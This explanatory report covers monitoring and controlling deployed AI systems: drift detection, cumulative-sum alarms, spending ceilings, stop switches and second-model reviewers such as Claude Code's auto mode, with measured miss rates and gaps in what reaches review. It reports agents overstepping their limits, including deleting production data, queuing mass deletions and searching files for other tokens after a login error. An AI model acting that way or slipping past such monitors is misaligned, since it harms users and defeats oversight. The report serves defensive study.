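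Measuring each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half the applicants were under 30 and half had high incomes, both last year and this year. If the young applicants used to be the poorer half and are now the richer half, the PSI is zero for both age and income, yet the model was not trained on any applicants who were both young and rich. Some tests compare several columns at once, but in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, two such tests could not reliably detect the weakest simulated drift, which flipped less than 0.6% of the values.

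### Harmless drift and hidden failures

A high PSI doesn't mean a model has become less accurate. If an advertising campaign attracts more people with stable jobs and long credit histories, the mix of applicants changes, but the model was trained on many such people and may even make fewer mistakes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that a model trained on fraud data from an earlier period showed no significant drop in performance in four later periods of 59,054 records each, although the inputs had shifted.

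A PSI also can't show why the inputs changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for its marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and the model rates some of them as riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The bank has to find the cause before it decides whether to retrain the model or correct the input.

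A change in P(y|x), the chance of default for given applicant details, is more dangerous because it may not affect the inputs. Suppose borrowers with variable-rate mortgages make up 30% of applicants both before and after interest rates rise, but their default rate goes from 3% to 9%. The PSI is zero, and the model gives these borrowers the same scores as before.

Models can also deteriorate without an obvious break in the data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They left out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 launches, training the model on one year of data and testing it at a random later date. Performance deteriorated as the model aged in 91% of the combinations.

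Some models declined gradually, but others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year of accurate predictions, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error stayed fairly low while the errors became much more variable. A company that tracks only the typical error would miss this change.

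A fixed model's average error can rise only if the data change in some way, including in P(y|x). Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their results do show that visible drift is a poor guide to when a model needs retraining, since some models coped well with drifting data. The 91% includes slow declines, so it doesn't mean that nine models in ten soon become useless.

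### Changes in the model's outputs

A lender can calculate the PSI for the model's scores as well as for its inputs, or track the approval rate. Monitoring these outputs filters out some harmless drift, because an input that the model barely uses can change a lot without affecting the scores.

Tracking the approval rate also catches some faults that the data checks miss. Say a lender receives 200 applications a day and normally approves 60% of them. The daily rate typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points through chance. If a failed connection removes all applicants' debts from the data and approvals jump to 85%, the change stands out on the first day.

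But averages can hide changes. du Pisanie and colleagues warn that shifts in two inputs may offset each other. For example, younger applicants might raise the average predicted risk while higher incomes lower it, leaving the average unchanged. The lender should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores, both overall and for important groups such as new customers. Even this comparison can't reveal a change in P(y|x), because a fixed model gives applicants with the same details the same score even if their actual risk has changed.

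### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Several methods estimate a model's current accuracy before any outcomes arrive. One is importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as giving more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones. Suppose the lender's model was right about 95% of salaried employees and 80% of students. When students made up 10% of applicants, its overall accuracy was 93.5%. If they now make up 40%, the estimate falls to

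0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%.

Other methods use a model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced one, Average Thresholded Confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). If a model is 90% accurate on test data, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of the test cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 82% of new cases exceed 0.7, it estimates the current accuracy at 82%. In tests on several standard datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

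Both methods can fail if P(y|x) has changed. Importance weighting assumes that the model still gets 80% of students right. Average Thresholded Confidence would keep its estimate at 90% while the real accuracy fell, because the model is as confident about the variable-rate borrowers after the rise in interest rates as before it. Garg and colleagues proved that, in general, working out accuracy without outcomes is as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Every such method therefore depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, which the company can't check without outcomes.

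*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a more recent method that looks for disagreement between slightly different versions of the same model. It samples many versions of the model's last layer, all consistent with the training data, and counts how often their answers differ from the original model's. An unusually high count triggers an alarm. D3M is meant to detect drift that makes the model less accurate and ignore other drift.

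With 50 new cases, D3M detected a real decline in 69% of trials on heart disease records, 74% on a set of photographs and 99% on microscope images of lymph nodes. With ten cases, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. Nguyen and colleagues kept the false alarm rate on unchanged data below 10%, but the detection rates varied greatly between runs. An older method reached 98% on the heart disease records with 50 cases.

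They also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The model learned from data collected before 2018 and lost little accuracy on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. This is encouraging, but both tests involve changes in who the patients are. If a new treatment changed the survival odds of the same kinds of patients, all the versions could agree on wrong predictions, and D3M could miss the failure.

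### When true outcomes arrive

A lender can see its first outcomes after a month, rather than a full year, because some borrowers miss their first payment. A rise in missed payments may point to a rise in defaults later. The lender can also compare the number of defaults predicted with the number that occurred. If 100 borrowers have an average predicted risk of 5%, the lender expects five defaults. If the model were accurate, ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so ten defaults would be a good reason to suspect the model.

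Many companies struggle to get such outcomes at all. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing or delayed correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report focuses on generative AI and collects opinions, so it doesn't measure how well any monitoring method works. But the same barrier applies to predictive models whose outcomes take months to appear.

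A company can get some correct answers early by paying experts to check a small sample. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch such a sample further by having a second model judge the unchecked cases. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = judged rate in unchecked cases + (true rate − judged rate in checked cases).

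Suppose the second model flags 4% of the unchecked cases as wrong. In the checked cases, it flags 3%, but experts find that 5% are wrong. The second model undercounts errors by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. Because the correction comes from true answers, the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model makes it noisier.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, with one checked and 15 unchecked cases in each round. As they added more noise to the images, the classifier's average error since launch passed the permitted limit at round 600. Their method raised the alarm around round 760, and a method that used only the checked cases raised it at round 800. A method that used no true answers raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at round 280. Their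 method raised the alarm at about round 500, and the method that used only checked cases did so at about round 530.

The second model shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, which is useful but modest. In most tests, the researchers accepted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer to detect a failure. Part of the delay comes from averaging the errors since launch, because a recent rise changes the average less after a long period of low errors.

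Business results usually arrive last, as Zillow's write-down did, and rarely identify the cause by themselves. A lender's profit can fall because its model has failed, its competitors have cut their rates, or people have lost their jobs.

### The cumulative-sum test

Once a company has a steady supply of checked cases, it has to decide when a rise in errors is more than chance. A simple daily alarm considers each day separately. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess errors from day to day, so it can detect a moderate rise that persists:

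S = max(0, S + x − baseline − k).

Here x is the day's error rate, the baseline is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total S starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it reaches a chosen limit. S never drops below zero, so a long run of good days can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

Suppose the lender checks 1,000 cases a day and the error rate rises from 2% to 5%. With k at 1.5 percentage points, each day adds about 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 points to S, so if the limit is 6, the alarm goes off after about four days. An alarm that triggers when a single day's error rate exceeds 6% has about a 7% chance of going off on any one day, so it takes about two weeks on average.

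The best value of k is half the rise the company wants to detect, so it is 1.5 here for a rise of 3 points. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, this choice gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. A smaller k suits smaller rises but makes the test slower to detect large ones.

The example makes the daily alarm look somewhat worse than it is, because 6% is a badly chosen limit. With 1,000 checked cases a day, an alarm set to go off above 3.5% errors would catch the rise on the first day 98% of the time and go off falsely about once in four years. The cumulative sum is more useful when the daily sample is small or the rise is slight, since one day's errors are then weak evidence.

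Results from other fields support this. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied both approaches to escalator faults and repairs. By the 16th observation, the cumulative sum was large enough to trigger an alarm even with a limit of one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A chart that judged each observation separately never detected the change, even with a limit of one false alarm in 50 observations.

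*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared how quickly the two approaches detect that a language model has started to make things up, at equal false alarm rates. Adding up the evidence shortened the delay by 4.5 tokens (words or word fragments), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 7.1.

### False alarms and detection delay

Making an alarm more sensitive also makes it go off more often when nothing is wrong. Statisticians measure both effects with the average run length, which JMP's software manual *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before an alarm. A good alarm has a long average run length while the model works and a short one after it fails.

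Suppose staff can check only 100 cases a day, and errors again rise from 2% to 5%. With k still at 1.5, the alarms compare roughly as follows:

| Alarm goes off at | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more errors in a day | 20 days | 1.8 days |
| 6 or more errors in a day | 2 months | 2.6 days |
| 7 or more errors in a day | 8 months | 4.3 days |
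| 8 or more errors in a day | 3 years | 7.8 days |
| Cumulative sum of 4 | 10 months | 3.3 days |
| Cumulative sum of 6 | 7 years | 4.7 days |

The cumulative sum with a limit of 4 detects failure sooner and raises fewer false alarms than a daily alarm at seven errors. Raising the limit from 4 to 6 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and delays detection by only another day and a half. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) states that, in general, the delay grows at most in proportion to the limit.

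The lender still has to decide how much delay in detection to tolerate. If each day of undetected errors costs $50,000 and investigating a false alarm costs $500, it should accept a false alarm every few weeks to catch errors a day sooner. If an alarm shuts down all lending, false alarms cost far more and a higher limit makes sense.

*KAISEN* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for medicine. It used cumulative sums to monitor whether models that predict disease remained fair to different groups of patients, and tested alarm limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 runs. Higher limits gave fewer false alarms but longer delays, and no limit detected the change in every run. The average delays exclude the missed runs, which makes the highest limit look better than it is. *KAISEN* recommends no default limit and warns that zero false alarms isn't automatically best, since a failing model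 keeps scoring patients until an alarm is raised.

False alarms become more frequent when a company monitors many inputs. If the lender tests 50 inputs every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect 15 false alarms in a 30-day month. If the tests are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on 39% of days. Staff who receive an alarm every two or three days may stop investigating them. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) points out that researchers mostly evaluate drift detectors with single tests on artificial changes, while companies run them continuously on many inputs. A detector's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how many alarms it will produce in a month.

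Combining several signs can reduce the delay in detecting drift. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasts, a detector that relied on forecast errors took 12 days to distinguish drift from normal variation and found 92% of cases. A combination of detectors took 4.2 days on average and found 97.8%, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, or about one unnecessary retraining a month.

Early detection didn't always restore a model's accuracy. After severe drift, retraining in *DriftGuard* cut the forecast error from 21.7% to 9.8%, still well above normal, because recent data no longer predicted the future well. A company also needs to know what to do when an alarm goes off. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners were unsure about baselines and which deviations should trigger action, and that some didn't know the plan after an anomaly.

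### Shadow running and gradual release

A company can also look for failures before giving a new model full control. In shadow running, the new model receives the same live cases as the old one, but the company only records its outputs and continues to act on the old model's. Nguyen and colleagues mention this as one possible response to an alarm. Because the new model uses live data connections, shadow running can reveal faults that a test on stored data would miss, without the new model's errors affecting decisions.

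The lender might find that the two models disagree about 6% of applicants and have experienced staff examine those cases. But disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and the lender will never find out for applicants the old model refused. Shadow running also can't show how people respond to the new model's decisions. A company that buys houses could run a new pricing model in shadow for months without learning which owners would have accepted the new prices.

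Gradual release fills this gap by letting the new model decide a small share of real cases, such as 5%, and increasing the share if the results are good. The company should choose the cases at random, because a low error rate on only simple applications may not mean the new model is better.

How much gradual release helps depends on what delays detection. Suppose the online shop needs about 300 checked refunds to distinguish a 5% error rate from the usual 2%. At 960 refunds a day, a full release reaches that number in under eight hours, while using the new model for only 5% of refunds takes about six days. The new model makes roughly 15 wrong refunds either way, so gradual release prevents few errors if someone checks each refund at once and acts immediately. If the shop reviews its refunds only once a day, however, a full release lets through about 48 wrong refunds before the first review,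 compared with two or three at a 5% share.

The benefit is much larger when outcomes take a fixed time to arrive. A lender that approves 1,000 loans a month and waits a year for defaults will have made 12,000 loans with a new model before it can judge the first month's. If the new model handles only 5% of loans, that number falls to 600. The smaller share doesn't shorten the wait, but if the model turns out to be wrong, 11,400 fewer loans are exposed to its errors.

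## What limits and monitoring stop an automated system before the damage is done?

An alert could not have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion took only nine seconds. A company needs a control that blocks or delays such commands, but it can rely more on monitoring to catch slower failures.

The time a company has depends on how much it can afford to lose:

time available = largest acceptable loss ÷ loss per minute.

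A company that can accept a loss of $500 would have 15 minutes to stop the online shop's faulty refunds, which cost $2,000 an hour. It would have almost two hours to stop the agent on the DN42 network, which spent about $4.50 a minute, but only 36 seconds to stop Mandiant's accounting agent. Someone who receives an alarm has to read it, work out which system is at fault and stop it, which might take ten minutes during the day and several hours at night. If the time available is shorter than that, or if one action can do all the damage, the company needs a hard limit, which is a ceiling or block that software outside the AI system enforces. A hard limit stops the action instead of reporting it.

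### Where to put a hard limit

An AI system can break a written prohibition unless a technical control enforces it, and many prohibitions are difficult to enforce that way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. A classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels suggest that even this is too high. These controls can block a particular command, file or website, but they can't inspect content, so they can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets". A company that depends on such a rule has to build its own check.

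The best place for a check is a point that every action has to pass. In trading, that point is the firm's gateway to the exchange. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) recommends a similar check for AI agents, using a "tool broker", a program that sits between the agent and the company's systems and examines each tool call before passing it on. For example, an agent could prepare a $75,000 payment, but the broker would hold the instruction until the required person had approved it. *CAGE-1* reports no measurements of how well this works. The check fails if the agent can bypass the broker, for instance by using a payment key saved in a file the agent can read.

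### Spending and rate ceilings

The accounting agent made about 15,000 calls an hour at roughly $3.33 each. If the company's gateway had tracked the total cost and blocked any call that would take it above $500, the agent would have stopped after 150 calls, or 36 seconds. The company would have lost $500 instead of $50,000, even if no one had been watching.

Such a ceiling has to count calls as they happen. One that relied on AWS's billing data, which can be up to a day old, would have let the agent spend all night. The gateway also has to add the cost of each call before sending it, because an agent that sends 40 calls at once could otherwise exceed the limit before the first cost appears. In 2017, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* described a similar mistake at a brokerage firm, whose system blocked a customer's orders only after accepting one that exceeded the credit limit.

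A spending limit can also allow much more than it appears to. A limit of $500 an hour allows $12,000 a day, and ten agents with separate $500 limits can spend $5,000 between them. The company therefore needs a daily limit and a combined limit for all agents as well.

A rate ceiling limits how often an agent can act, which gives people more time to respond to an alarm but doesn't cap the loss. At 60 calls a minute, the accounting agent would have taken two and a half minutes to spend $500 and would have spent about $12,000 in an hour.

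### Trading limits required by law

US law requires brokers and dealers to have hard limits if they can send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. The SEC adopted the requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The main duty, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), is to limit the financial exposure that this access could create.

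According to the SEC, a firm's controls must prevent orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also reject individual orders whose price or size looks wrong. If a customer with a $10 million threshold has already used $9.8 million, the firm should reject another order for $300,000, even if its price and size are normal. It should also reject an order at ten times the last market price, however much credit the customer has left.

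In a failure like Knight Capital's, a limit on the total position matters most, because a size limit on each order would have let nearly all of the small trades through. A limit on the total could have stopped the program almost at once. The SEC's market access rule was already in force, and the agency found that Knight had violated it.

The rule also requires firms to keep the controls under their direct and exclusive control and to send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately. Each year, firms must review how well the controls work, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply, according to Mondaq's summary. The rule does not impose such duties on an online shop, so the shop would have to set limits for its refund agent voluntarily.

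Supervisors still find faults in these controls. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists the latest. Some firms set their thresholds at unreasonable levels or could not show why they had chosen them. Others excluded certain order types from price checks, relied on several separate systems without looking at the combined total, or let a trading venue set their limits. Firms also raised limits during the day without proper approval or without making sure they returned to the old level. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reported several of the same faults in 2022, so those have persisted, but FINRA doesn't publish how many firms have them.

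The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also released new algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. But at some firms nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA's findings are more positive than FINRA's, but they don't show that British firms are safer, because ten firms are a small sample and FINRA publishes faults and good practices without an overall verdict.

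Brokers distinguish hard blocks, which reject an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee releases it. FINRA recommends that employees record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. It also advises firms to test whether their hard blocks trigger. The same test would be useful for an AI agent's spending ceiling, because a ceiling the agent has never reached may not work.

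### Stop switches

A stop switch halts a whole system at once. It shouldn't depend on the AI system's cooperation, so it has to cut the connection or withdraw the credentials, not just tell the agent to stop. It also has to cancel actions that are waiting to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. An automated reviewer blocked the commands. If it hadn't, the queued deletions might have run even after someone closed the agent's window.

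Somebody also needs clear permission to use the switch before they understand the problem. Knight's technicians did not have that permission. A company can avoid a costly delay for discussion by deciding beforehand which events justify an immediate stop, or by having software stop the system automatically.

Stopping an automated system can also cause damage. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them missing from both the old location and the new one. Companies should therefore test the stop switch during real work, ideally on a copy of the data, to see what state it leaves the system in.

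### Credentials, delayed deletion and backups

Narrow credentials can prevent a harmful action even if the agent attempts it. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion. FINRA recommends least privilege for "human and non-human accounts", which would include the accounts that agents use.

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. METR's stolen key cost about $20 a minute for three weeks. A key that expired after an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,200, provided the thief could not get a new one. It is doubtful that expiry would have stopped METR's attacker, who had lasting access to the server and might have collected each new key as it arrived. A spending cap on the key would have limited the loss more reliably.

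Confirmation before a deletion helps only if someone other than the agent has to confirm. If a hosting company's software responds to a deletion request with "Are you sure?", an agent can reply "yes". Railway's 48-hour delay is more robust because it needs no judgment at the moment of deletion. It gives people two days to notice a deletion that would otherwise be final in nine seconds, so ordinary monitoring becomes useful again. The drawbacks are that the company pays for storage a little longer and that data someone wants gone quickly stays around. A shop could likewise hold large refunds for a few hours before sending the money.

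Backups need separate credentials so that a command that deletes the data cannot also delete the backups. FINRA advises brokers to encrypt backups, store them away from the main network and regularly practice restoring them. A backup is little help if nobody can find it quickly, as happened at PocketOS. More frequent backups also limit how much a company can lose. If it backs up every six hours, a deletion can destroy up to six hours of bookings.

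### Logs and simple alarms

Monitoring an agent starts with a log of its tool calls. A useful entry records the time, the tool, the exact parameters, the credential, the result and the person whose request started the work. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it. Mandiant also advises companies to collect data on how much text their agents process, calls between applications, access to sensitive material and outgoing network traffic, according to Help Net Security. But Sure points out that a log proves only what happened, so a company could have perfect records of a payment that should never have gone out.

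An alarm for repeated calls would have suited the accounting agent. At 250 calls a minute, the agent would have failed five times in just over a second. If the alarm had paused it after the fifth failure, the loss would have been under $20. The alarm should count failures rather than all identical calls, because agents also repeat calls for good reasons, such as checking every minute whether a long job has finished.

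Such an alarm would miss an agent that builds on its first mistake with different actions. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), by the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, describes this danger. For example, an agent might restart a service, change its settings and then replace its server, making a different call each time. An alarm that counted changes to the same system within an hour would detect this pattern.

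Alarms for unusual access compare an action with what the agent or its credential normally does. PocketOS's token was meant for domains, so a request to delete storage should have stood out immediately. The alarm would still have come too late unless it also paused the request. An agent that does varied work also often takes unusual actions, most of them harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million actions:

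- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or about one in 106. When harmful actions are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would get about 101 alarms, roughly one of them true. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than eight hours, and an employee who had already seen 80 false alarms that day might well dismiss the true one. Reid and colleagues list this kind of overload, in which oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene", among the dangers of systems with many agents.

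Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are true. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only one alarm in 101 would be true. Cutting the false flag rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the proportion to about one in 12.

The company can also monitor fewer actions. Suppose all the harmful actions are among the 5% that can delete data, move money or change access, and the monitor examines only those. It would still raise 95 true alarms per million actions, but only 499 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be true. Choosing the 5% is difficult, because any harmful action outside it goes unchecked.

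### A second model as reviewer

Alarms written in advance can't detect whether an action is what the user wanted, so some companies now have a second AI model review an agent's actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing files inside the project, because developers can usually restore the earlier version. The second model reviews most other actions, including system commands and calls to outside services.

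The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reconsiders it with more careful reasoning and makes the final decision. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks a person to take over, or ends the run if the agent is working unattended.

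Tests on ordinary mistakes, as opposed to attacks, give very different results:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions blocked | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Claude at Anthropic | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in a coding study | 937 of 1,053 (89%) | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) | BestHub |

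The 52 real actions most closely resemble the failures at PocketOS and Replit. They come from sessions in which Claude went further than its user wanted, and an employee stopped it or someone noticed the problem later. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

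The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 49 of the full system's blocks would be correct. That is acceptable here because the agent can usually just try again after a wrong block, whereas a false alarm sent to a person takes up working time.

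BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result, an 81% miss rate, from a separate stress test. The testers put targets that the agent was allowed to change next to ones it was not, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday work. The test also revealed a weakness in how auto mode chooses which actions to review. BestHub's percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer because auto mode automatically allows actions of their type, so a better reviewer would not have caught them.

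Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used auto mode, the agent did something at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request. This shows that serious mistakes still get through, but it isn't a failure rate for all sessions, because the flagged ones were more suspicious to begin with. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, independent measurements on ordinary work would be valuable.

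A reviewer can also miss harm that the command doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a reviewer that runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and examines what changed. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the update because the user had requested exactly that. The new reviewer blocked it because the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes in the sandbox. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and the review cost about two cents per task. The method suits work on files and local databases. It would have been harder to use at PocketOS, because a request to an outside company's servers takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

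Stricter settings can make a reviewer block too much legitimate work to be useful. *Parallax* (2026) presents another system that checks agents' actions and tests it on 50 legitimate ones. The default setting blocked none, while the strictest blocked 18. A classifier trained to detect planted instructions in text caused 14 of those blocks by mistaking ordinary emails and file changes for such instructions. Even the default setting could have a false alarm rate of 5%, because 50 actions are too few to rule that out. In the example above, a rate of only 1% produced about 100 false alarms a day.

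Companies also need to check that the reviewer is on. By November 12, 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that another program starts, which are the most likely to run unattended, begin in manual mode. A developer whose overnight job keeps stopping for approval might switch off all the checks instead of choosing auto mode.

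### Matching controls to incidents

The table below lists the main incidents with the earliest sign that someone could have noticed, the time it left to act, and a control that would probably have prevented or sharply reduced the harm. These judgements are made with hindsight. Before a failure, the decisive sign is hard to pick out because many similar signs usually mean nothing, as the 97 emails at Knight seemed to mean nothing. The judgements also assume that the company would have set up the control correctly, and FINRA's findings show that this is far from certain.

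Nearly all of these controls work without detecting that the AI system has made a mistake. A spending ceiling, for example, limits losses whether the agent has made an error or a thief is using a stolen key. Zillow is the main exception, because a cap on purchases could have limited its losses, but ending them required someone to recognize that the forecasts were wrong.

| Incident | Earliest visible signal | Time available | Control |
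|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | "Power Peg disabled" emails before the market opened | 89 minutes before trading, then about a second | Automatic block when the account passed its $2 million limit |
| Accounting agent | Repeated failures of the same tool | 36 seconds until a $500 loss | Spending ceiling or limit on retries |
| Agent on the DN42 network | Large new servers in the activity log | Almost two hours until a $500 loss | Limit on the number and size of servers |
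| Zillow Offers | Resale prices below forecast | Weeks to months | Cap on purchases until resales confirmed the forecasts |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Moffatt's refund claim | None for Moffatt, days for later customers | Fixed, approved wording for answers about refunds |
| Replit | A destructive command during a code freeze | Seconds at most | No access to production data from development work |
| PocketOS | Use of a domain token to delete storage | Nine seconds or less | Delayed deletion, or a token restricted to domains |
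| AWS Cost Explorer, by the Financial Times' account | A request to delete the environment | Unknown | Narrower role and a second person's approval |
| METR's stolen key | Unexplained use of the key | Three weeks | Spending ceiling on the key, which METR had no way to set |
| Meta's data exposure | A change that opened user data to many engineers | None before the exposure, about two hours to end it | Second person's approval for broad changes to access |

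## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Several incidents might have ended better if someone had reviewed the action first. People can notice problems that no software check covers. For example, a clerk might remember that a customer called yesterday about a different order. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to judge its work while it runs.

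If an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and a clerk catches four out of five of those errors, only 0.4% of refunds go out wrong. The benefit depends on how many errors the clerk catches, and in one recent experiment people caught fewer than one in seven dangerous actions.

### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert students to an event, they missed it more often than students working without the aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

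Automation bias is harder to recognize in everyday work, because a low override rate can also mean that the system makes few errors. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million automated disability ratings for American veterans. The system awarded significantly higher benefits than human raters would have, so staff probably let many mistakes through.

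People also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked a small group of volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If refund clerks behaved the same way, improving the agent would help less than expected. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If the clerk still missed 16% of the errors, the share of all refunds that are wrong and get past her would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%. If she began to miss 30%, it would fall only to 0.3%.

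Approval fatigue sets in when software asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They approved or rejected commands in a coding task, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

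The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own files may do better. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly get through more requests, and the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing people with the automated reviewer in its own product.

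The software reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so having a person check every request as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

### What users do with permission requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those who reject a plan may just prefer another approach, but they evidently read it.

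About 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Anthropic points out that the shift toward automatic approval among experienced users may partly reflect personal preference.

People who approve actions one by one still miss some serious mistakes. Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic examined, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

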